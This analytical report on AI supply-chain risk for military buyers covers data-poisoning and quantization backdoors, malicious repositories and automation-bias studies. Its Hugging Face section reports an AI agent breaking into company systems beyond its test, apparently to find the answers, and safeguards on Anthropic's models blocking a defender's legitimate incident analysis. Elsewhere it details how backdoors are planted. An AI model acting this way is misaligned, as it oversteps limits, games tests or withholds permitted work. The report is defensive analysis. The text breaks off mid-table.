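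Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the switch to German. Clean training soon made these false alarms rare, so a tester would be less likely to stumble on the backdoor. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed it either, since none of the poisoned model's scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by more than one percentage point.

Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much better. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained the model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew that the backdoor involved German. A developer who doesn't know what to look for would have to hope that its normal safety training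 covers it.

Two studies fit this explanation. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, disabled it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used preference data from the same public collection, but its backdoor, which made an AI agent run a malicious command on the user's computer, survived almost unchanged. The collection is about harmful conversations, so it probably taught the agent little about which commands to avoid.

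### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu and colleagues addressed two gaps in the 250-document study, which had tested only simple behaviours and no realistic sequence of later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The trigger could be as ordinary as a folder path containing the word "anthropic". A path containing the name of a weapons programme might also work, and the victim's own files would contain it.

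With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, and the rate on a single attempt was 50.9%. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable, at least in this range. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's figure was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean agents on ability tests.

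This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 short documents. With 250 documents, the agents did not issue the command in any of the five training runs.

Document counts are not quite comparable, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so it takes about 2,100 of them to match the amount of poisoned text in the 2025 experiment. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests, again counting 32 attempts at each. That rate might satisfy an attacker with many targets, but it is far less reliable than the gibberish attack in the 2025 experiment.

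The results at smaller doses also don't confirm that the necessary number stays constant. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, with larger models trained on larger datasets. Hu and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, and results varied widely in the tests they did repeat, so the differences could be due to chance. The figure of 250 is therefore best read as a result for one simple behaviour, and a buyer shouldn't treat it as the number of documents that would compromise any model.

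### Bias and false facts

An attacker might prefer to plant a slight bias rather than a trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the promoted company. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% poisoned data, this share rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points of the increase remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its bias.

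The bias faded more in larger models, but larger versions of Hu and colleagues' agents produced the malicious command more often. The results may differ because fine-tuning data contain many ordinary comparisons and opinions but almost nothing that involves a rare trigger. All these models are tiny by current standards, so neither trend is sure to continue in a frontier model.

False facts in training data can do harm without any trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models trained on the data more likely to give harmful answers, but standard medical benchmarks did not reliably detect the difference. That share is about six times the 0.00016% in the gibberish experiment,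 but the figures aren't directly comparable because the medical misinformation affects answers to ordinary questions, while the gibberish rule stays dormant without its trigger.

The medical result is arguably more worrying for a defence buyer. An analyst would notice gibberish at once, but a plausible, wrong figure for a missile's range could end up in a briefing unnoticed. Rare subjects may be especially vulnerable because there is little correct text to offset the false text. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile and found that the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. The same may well be true of specific radars or munitions, since many of their details are secret.

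They also tested a defence: checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established facts and the relations between them. A military user could do something similar with verified equipment data, but it would help only with facts already in the database.

### Getting poison into the data

Anthropic argued that getting poisoned documents into the training data was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the exact number required. Developers choose which pages to collect, extract the text and discard most of it.

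Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of websites. They worked on saved copies of web pages, so as not to harm real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page then passes the filters | 5.5% |
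| All three | about 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for an automated campaign. The true number could be higher, since some sites block automated posting, and commercial developers may filter differently from the open project whose tools the researchers used. Advertisements did not work as a route into the dataset, because the software does not extract their content.

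The type of poison also affects how easily it can be removed. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The 250-document study used gibberish, so its documents would be among the easier ones to stop. Hu and colleagues got their best results with ordinary-looking prose, which is much harder for a filter to detect.

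### Poison in fine-tuning data

An attacker needs fewer examples to poison fine-tuning, but must first get them into a dataset that the developer usually keeps private. Souly and colleagues point out that this data often comes from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They fitted a curve to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

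success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero. Any number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so *n* stops mattering. With 50 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate between 85% and 86%, whether the dataset holds 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit about as well.

The order of the data did matter. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning and enough clean examples followed, the backdoor almost disappeared.

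Other studies also find that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed varies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that about 50 were enough for a backdoor that makes models of 1 to 8 billion parameters stop refusing harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent secretly operate other software, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. More complicated behaviours seem to require more examples.

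A defence organisation has more control over fine-tuning data than over pre-training data. If a contractor fine-tunes a model on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs drawn from a brigade's old reports, fifty bad pairs might be enough for a simple backdoor. But one person could read all 10,000 in about nine working weeks, at two minutes a pair.

### What a buyer can ask about data

A buyer can't read all the training data behind a foundation model, but it can ask how the supplier chose and checked that data.

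| Question for the supplier | Why it is worth asking |
|---|---|
| How much of the pre-training text comes from pages where strangers can post? | A supplier that can't give even a rough figure has a poor record of provenance. |
| Do your filters treat comments separately, and do you compare each page with older copies? | Graf and colleagues suggest both. A filter that scores whole pages may pass a good article with a poisoned comment below it. |
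| How much harmless test poison do your filters catch? | The catch rate determines how many documents an attacker has to plant. |
| Who wrote the fine-tuning examples, and who checked them? | A few dozen bad examples may be enough. |
| Do you keep a searchable copy of the data behind each version? | If someone later discovers a trigger, the supplier can look for it and work out which versions learned from it. |

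A supplier may reasonably insist on answering confidentially, because details of its sources and filters could help an attacker get past them. The buyer can still write the answers into the contract and ask again with each new version of the model.

Good answers reduce the risk but do not remove it, so Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do. For instance, an agent that drafts supply requests does not need to download programs, and the buyer can block it from doing so regardless of what its training data contained.

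All of these questions rely on the supplier being honest. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious developer controls the whole dataset, so it doesn't need to limit the poison to a small share. The developer could also lie about where the data came from. A buyer who suspects the supplier therefore gains little by asking.

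## Tampering between release and use

The model a buyer's staff use may differ from the one the buyer tested. Engineers often compress a model after testing so that it fits smaller hardware, and the file may have passed through a public website and a contractor's computers before reaching them. Someone could alter the model at any of these points. In one kind of attack, the buyer's own engineers unknowingly activate a backdoor when they compress the model.

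### How compression can activate a backdoor

Hardware in the field has little memory. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, give about 6 to 8 gigabytes as typical for a soldier's handheld device. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantization saves this space by rounding each weight *w* to a coarser scale. In the simplest version, the scale has a fixed step *s*:

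compressed weight = *s* × round(*w* / *s*)

If compression rounds each weight to the nearest 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models could therefore differ in every weight and still compress to the same model. Before compression, small differences across a billion weights may be enough for one model to translate "enemy" correctly while the other translates it as "ally".

An attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once its weights are rounded to compress it. If the buyer tests the model only before compressing it, the tests will miss the bad behaviour that soldiers later encounter. The attacker needs no access to the buyer's computers, because the buyer does the rounding. The compression itself triggers the bad behaviour, so nobody has to type a secret phrase.

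Egashira and colleagues first planted backdoors of this kind in language models in 2024. Smith and Ingram cite similar attacks on object-detection models, which might be used to pick out vehicles in drone footage.

### What the researchers measured

Dardini and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, each with 1 to 1.3 billion weights. Two, Meta's NLLB-200 and M2M100, translated English radio messages into Ukrainian. The other two, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B, summarised political texts. They compressed each model with two common methods, LLM.int8() and NF4. LLM.int8() stores most weights in 8 bits but keeps unusually large values in 16 bits. NF4 uses 4 bits, so each weight can take only 16 values before scaling.

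The researchers counted how many friend-or-foe terms the translation models reversed in 1,000 invented messages about patrols, contacts and checkpoints. For the other two models, a separate program scored the political slant of each summary from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared the average scores before and after compression.

| Model | Measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
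| NLLB-200-1.3B | Friend-or-foe terms reversed | 0% | 55.96% | 82.27% |
| M2M100-1.2B | Friend-or-foe terms reversed | 0% | 83.32% | 85.02% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Shift to the right | 0 (reference) | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Shift to the right | 0 (reference) | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The translation result is the stronger of the two, because a reversed term is plainly wrong. General translation quality also fell somewhat after compression. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, NLLB-200 dropped from about 23 to 17, and M2M100 lost between 2 and 6 points. A strict acceptance test might catch a drop of that size, but a hurried tester might attribute it to compression, which often reduces quality a little.

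The political shift of up to 0.33 is harder to interpret. The researchers measured it from the full-precision models, which therefore score zero, but nobody showed that they were neutral. The researchers had trained them on left-leaning answers to hide the right-wing slant, so part of the shift may come from those models leaning left. The scoring program may also be biased.

Every figure comes from a single run, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Results can vary a lot. For example, the 8-bit version of NLLB-200 reversed 55.96% of terms in the main test but 83.99% in a later one. The messages also came from templates with a limited vocabulary, which probably made the reversal easier to teach than it would be with real radio traffic. The results also don't show what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

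### When the attacker guesses the wrong method

An insider at a contractor may know how the buyer will compress a model, but an outsider who uploads one to a public website has to guess. To test how much a wrong guess matters, Dardini and colleagues prepared backdoors for 8-bit compression and compressed the models to 4 bits in three ways.

When quantized with NF4, NLLB-200 still reversed 46.33% of friend-or-foe terms, but it reversed only 5.12% with each of the other two methods, which also use 4 bits. In M2M100, the backdoor nearly vanished under all three methods. The right-wing slant disappeared from Llama, and only a trace of it remained in Gemma.

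A buyer would be taking a risk by relying on an unusual compression method for safety, because when the researchers varied how they hid the backdoor, NLLB-200's figure with NF4 rose from 46.33% to 71.75%. M2M100 scored below 10 on BLEU in the NF4 test, compared with 35 for NLLB-200, so its backdoor may have weakened partly because the model no longer translated well.

### What this could mean for a military user

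Dardini and colleagues infer that a reversed friend-or-foe term could lead allied units on the battlefield to misjudge a threat or respond too late. They also infer that a slanted summary could change how analysts at headquarters frame a foreign crisis, even if it contained no obvious factual error. They add that soldiers might reject a translation tool entirely after one bad failure, which would be algorithm aversion if the repaired tool were reliable.

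These are reasonable worries, but the researchers did not test soldiers or analysts, or use a live military system. Some of the errors might be easy to notice. In one of their examples, an order about an ally becomes "Target identified as enemy, hold fire", which a careful listener would probably question, whereas "Hostile forces approaching from north" contains no such sign of an error.

The attack also works only if the buyer tests the full model, compresses it and never tests it again. Dardini and colleagues don't claim that armed forces generally do this. How often they do is an open question, and it affects the real risk more than whether the backdoor reverses 56% or 85% of terms.

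### Testing the file that people will use

According to Dardini and colleagues, testing the compressed models would have exposed the bad behaviour in all their experiments. This makes the attack much easier to catch than a backdoor with a secret trigger. If the compressed translator reverses friend-or-foe terms at random 56% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 terms in a test right is less than one in ten million. At the 5.12% rate from the transfer test, a tester would need about 57 terms for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

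The test has to include such terms, though. A general quality score averages over thousands of words, so errors in the few that matter most hardly affect it. A sensible test set for a military translator would therefore concentrate on mistakes that could get someone killed, such as reversed identities, wrong coordinates and a missing "not". Testers can run the same messages through the full and compressed versions and examine every disagreement.

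Changes other than compression can also make an earlier test result out of date. The same weights can give different answers under different standing instructions, or with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. The surrounding software can also affect the answers, for example if a handheld cuts off the last line of a long order that the test computer processed in full. The safest test uses the exact file, settings and software that staff will use, preferably on the same type of device.

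The buyer then has to repeat the test after every conversion or update. If a full assessment takes six weeks and the supplier issues a new version each month, the testers will never catch up. The buyer can instead run a short automatic test after every change and reserve the full assessment for new models and new uses. It can also skip some updates, but this means running older software for longer. These tests could still miss a secret trigger.

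### Public repositories and what comes with a model

An attacker also has to get the altered model to its victims, and can do so through a public repository. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. One person spending an hour on each model would need well over a thousand working years to check them all.

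The malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2024 and 2025 could run code as soon as they were loaded, because their file format can hold programs as well as weights. Formats that contain only weights avoid this problem, but old files remain in circulation. Smith and Ingram point out that Keras, a popular machine-learning library, introduced a safe mode but could still load files from older versions using the old, vulnerable code. Updating the library was therefore not enough to protect its users.

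In a more recent case, Tech Jack Solutions warned that a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had given its users software that steals passwords and access tokens. The company cited 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. That figure comes from a single vendor, and download counters can include automated requests, so far fewer people may have run the file.

Even if the weights are intact, something delivered with them may have been tampered with. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists malicious adapters and altered tokenizers among the weak points. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a large model for a particular task. A tokenizer splits text into fragments and gives each one a number, so altering it changes the model's input. An intelligence section might spend months vetting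 a large model, then download an adapter from an unknown source because it produces neater reports. Tests on the large model alone would not cover the combination.

Attackers can also get in through ordinary software. Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a fake package with the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building models. Computers that installed the fake sent usernames and system files to the attackers. RUSI's commentary compares such attacks to swapping the bolts in a trusted warehouse, because everyone who builds with them inherits the defect. It cites a 2025 attack that spread through a public registry of reusable code and compromised up to 25,000 projects.

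### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems on 9 July 2026 and remained active until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agent's hacking ability, and Hugging Face believes the agent was looking for the answers to the test.

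Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agent had reached some internal datasets and several credentials (the passwords and digital keys that the company's services use). It reported no evidence of tampering with public models, an urgent concern for anyone who had downloaded one. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) carried the same assurance.

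Hugging Face gave more detail in a 27 July report, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to the report, the agent had entered the company's internal network and the systems that manage its source code. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. It also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face stated that no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

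Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruder could not have published one. Hugging Face could examine only the records and machines it had, and most of the public account comes from the company itself. On that evidence, the agent probably did not alter any hosted model, and it does not seem to have tried. A foreign intelligence service with the same access might have spent those four days secretly changing a popular translation model.

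Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face now advises defenders to find and vet, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. For a Western military cyber unit, that would be far better than having to decide during an attack whether to trust a Chinese model.

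### What hashes, signatures and inventories prove

A buyer who had recorded a model's *hash* (a file fingerprint, also called a checksum) before 9 July could check whether the file had changed without relying on Hugging Face's assurance. The buyer can download the file again, compute its hash and compare the two. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. With SHA-256, a standard method, the chance that an accidental change leaves the hash the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, effectively zero. The check works only if the recorded hash comes from somewhere the attacker could not reach, because an intruder who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it.

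A *digital signature* largely solves that problem. The supplier makes the signature by combining the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder who alters the file cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. But if the intruder steals that key, the altered file will pass as genuine until the supplier finds out and cancels the key.

Neither check can show that the file was sound when the supplier signed it. A signature identifies the signer, but a publisher who planted a quantization backdoor could still give the file a valid one.

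Compressing a model creates another gap, because the compressed file has a new hash and the supplier's signature on the original no longer covers it. Whoever compresses the model should record the hashes of both files and the settings used, test the compressed file and then sign it. If the tool gives the same output every time, a second engineer can repeat the compression and compare hashes to check whether someone altered the file during the process. This check would miss the backdoor that Dardini and colleagues studied, because the compression there works as it should and both engineers would get the same compromised file.

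A *model bill of materials* is an inventory of what went into a model, such as the base model, datasets, adapters and conversion tools. It adapts the software bill of materials, whose importance the US government recognised in 2021. It is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a developer announces that one of its adapters contained malicious code, a defence ministry with good inventories can find every affected system in an afternoon instead of having to ask each contractor. But the supplier writes the list and may leave things out, sometimes because its own suppliers never disclosed them. RUSI's commentary also warns that some AI components change continuously, outside the buyer's control, so even an accurate list can soon be out of date.

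| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash from a separate source | The file is the same as the one somebody fingerprinted | That file may already have contained a backdoor |
| Digital signature | The holder of the key signed this exact file | The signer may be careless or malicious, or a thief may have the key |
| Model bill of materials | The supplier has declared these components | The list may be incomplete, false or out of date |
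| Tests on the compressed file | The model behaved acceptably on the test inputs | A secret trigger may not have been among them |

When the supplier runs the model, the buyer never holds the file and so cannot fingerprint it. The buyer can send the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers, but ordinary randomness will produce some changes, and a careful intruder could leave the answers to common questions unchanged. A contract can forbid changes the buyer has not approved, but the buyer would still need access to the supplier's records, or an independent inspector with that access, to detect a breach.

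## The West Point experiment on following wrong advice

If a faulty model passes every test before delivery, only its users can still catch its mistakes. Armed forces rely on them to do so, but few researchers have checked how well military personnel do this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young members of the public. The cadets followed wrong advice from a supposed AI less than half as often as the public did.

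People can trust an automated system too much or too little. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

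### Ten aircraft and nine conditions

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. A guide showed them three features to look for: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft obscured. The last five rounds were harder, and one feature could be missing altogether.

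After each first answer, a "team member" offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied three things: whether the on-screen text attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it said the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

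For the main analysis, the researchers used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the guide. They sorted these rounds into four outcomes:

| | Participant changes the answer to match the AI | Participant does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice is wrong | Automation bias: 3.9% of cadets' rounds, 9.0% of the public's | Correct rejection |
| AI advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion: 44.4% of cadets' rounds, 45.1% of the public's |

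These are shares of all the rounds in the analysis, 516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times and the public 143 times.

The paper also gives adjusted rates of automation bias, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice the rates across all rounds because they count only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total. Without adjustment, the rate in those rounds is 7.8% for cadets (20 out of 258, which is half of 516) and 18.0% for the public (143 out of 796). Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and participants' knowledge and opinions of AI hardly changes these figures.

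A commander who wants to know how often staff will go along with an AI's mistake should use the higher pair of figures. Cadets did so about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence interval is wide (4.4% to 12.1%) because it is based on only 20 errors, but it doesn't overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

### Did people really reject so much good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, and that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting right advice. The first conclusion is doubtful because they defined "following" the AI as changing an answer to match it. A cadet who had already given the right answer when the AI agreed had nothing to change, but they seem to have counted this as a rejection.

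The totals support this reading. With nine equally likely conditions, 236 cadets and five easier rounds each, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. There would be far fewer if the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. If the advice was correct in about 258 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down 89% of all correct advice. More likely, they agreed with it in most of those rounds.

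A rough correction is possible if first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, where cadets got 77% right and the public 52%. On that assumption, wrong AI advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 10% of the time and the public about 35%. Right advice led cadets to correct a wrong answer about half the time, and the public only about a fifth. These estimates are crude because practice had no time limit. If they are even roughly right, the cadets handled both kinds of advice better than the public did, a result more favourable to them than the published one.

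The paper itself notes that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### Trust in a label

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The public hardly reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence of reliability.

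Giving weight to test results is a good habit as long as the evidence is sound. It did not help in the experiment, because "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. Since suppliers choose which test results to publish, an officer who has learned to respect such results could be more easily misled than someone who ignores them.

### Did military education make the difference?

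Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching helps explain the result. All cadets learn the basics of working with AI, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–25. The cadets were also more excited about AI than the public and saw more uses for it, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points.

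The experiment can't isolate the effect of teaching, though, because nobody tested the cadets before they were taught. West Point selects its students, and they expect to use military technology in their careers, which gives them a reason to take an aircraft-recognition task seriously. They received a little course credit for taking part, and 45% of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. The public sample came from nine countries. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

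Skill at the task could also explain the gap. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses little by accepting a machine's suggestion, and doing so may even be sensible. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the education argument. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, participants who knew more about it should have made fewer of these errors. General military training might still have helped, or West Point may attract people who don't change their minds easily. The academy could test the effect of AI training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a new class first, then testing both halves.

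The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. They argue that the gap matters little because the aircraft task has not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is fair, but the second is harder to accept for people under 26 who have been to university, many of whom will have started using chatbots between the two surveys. That experience could have made them more trusting of AI or more wary of it, and researchers would need a new public sample to find out which.

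Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what caused the difference. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, cautioned that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

### The nine-country study

The public sample came from an earlier study that used the same task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They scored each person's background in AI on an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience.

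People with a little background relied on AI the most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25%, compared with 20% for people at the bottom of the index and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better.

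The West Point paper places the cadets further along this curve than the public, towards the end where people trust AI about as much as they should. The cadets' average index was 0.41, against 0.25 for the public. But in the 2023 study's fitted curve, a background of *x* changes the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds) by

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This is greatest at *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average, so the curve would put them at the point of greatest reliance. The comparison is loose, because the later study weighted the index differently and the unadjusted averages in the earlier one peak nearer 0.2. Even so, the curve gives only weak support to the idea that AI education explains the cadets' results.

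Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but the West Point results suggest otherwise. Results from cadets may likewise not hold for sergeants, pilots or colonels. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, other services and people later in their careers.

### What the aircraft task leaves out

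The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete a survey in which nobody could get hurt. But an officer using AI-assisted targeting, as US forces did in Iran, may be tired and have a commander waiting for an answer.

The officer's AI will also be right much more often than the one in the experiment, which was wrong about half the time. This could make matters worse, because an officer who has received 200 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies.

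The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a sentry who relies on a drone detector may stop watching the sky and miss a drone that the detector does not recognise. The experiment couldn't measure this, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

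The participants received a scripted verdict of friend or enemy, not advice from a language model, although Defense One described the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". A staff officer using GenAI.mil gets fluent paragraphs with reasons, and can ask for more.

In an essay published before the cadet study, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) warned that merely putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She also pointed out that human intervention can be a mistake. For example, the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than they can. She recommends testing people together with their equipment and training them for the task, which armed forces can require of their users more easily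 than a software company can.

### When the adviser is a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested how people respond to a real chatbot. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant answered seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

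Participants with access to the chatbot, a version of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short, confident explanation. The researchers chose at random which puzzles it would get wrong.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

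People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Those with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average against 65% for people who worked alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own reasoning. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the result. However, the experiments did not record how people reached their answers, so someone who examined the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would still be counted as surrendering.

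Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* said the experiments found that people rely on AI even when they know it is wrong. The experiments did not show that, and the participants' confidence suggests that most of them didn't know the AI was wrong.

Accepting the chatbot's answers isn't necessarily foolish either. In the first experiment, access to it raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 14 when it was wrong. At those rates, people would do better on average with a chatbot that was right only 37% of the time than with none, and modern models solve puzzles like these far more reliably than that. The danger is greater where a single mistake can do serious harm, or where someone has caused the mistake deliberately. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give wrong answers, and most people who consulted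 it in those cases accepted its answer.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. On a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, 32.6% of this group were right, compared with 46.9% of those with no time limit. The limit did not make people noticeably more willing to accept a wrong answer from the chatbot, since they already did so about three-quarters of the time. But those who rejected its answer under time pressure were less likely to find the right one themselves. An officer in a hurry may suspect that an AI's plan is flawed but have no time to make a better one.

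In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for everyone else, but still followed wrong advice more often than not. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective rather than generally more suspicious. Because the same people received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

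Feedback may be hard to provide in military work. An intelligence analyst might wait months to learn whether an assessment was right, or never find out. Exercises with known answers could provide some of that feedback.

### Why the cadets seem so much more careful

The fall in accuracy is a fairer way to compare the West Point and Wharton results than the rate at which people followed wrong advice, which was about 8% for the cadets and about 80% for Wharton's participants. The Wharton rate covers only puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, presumably often because they were stuck.

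| | West Point cadets | Comparable public | Wharton, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
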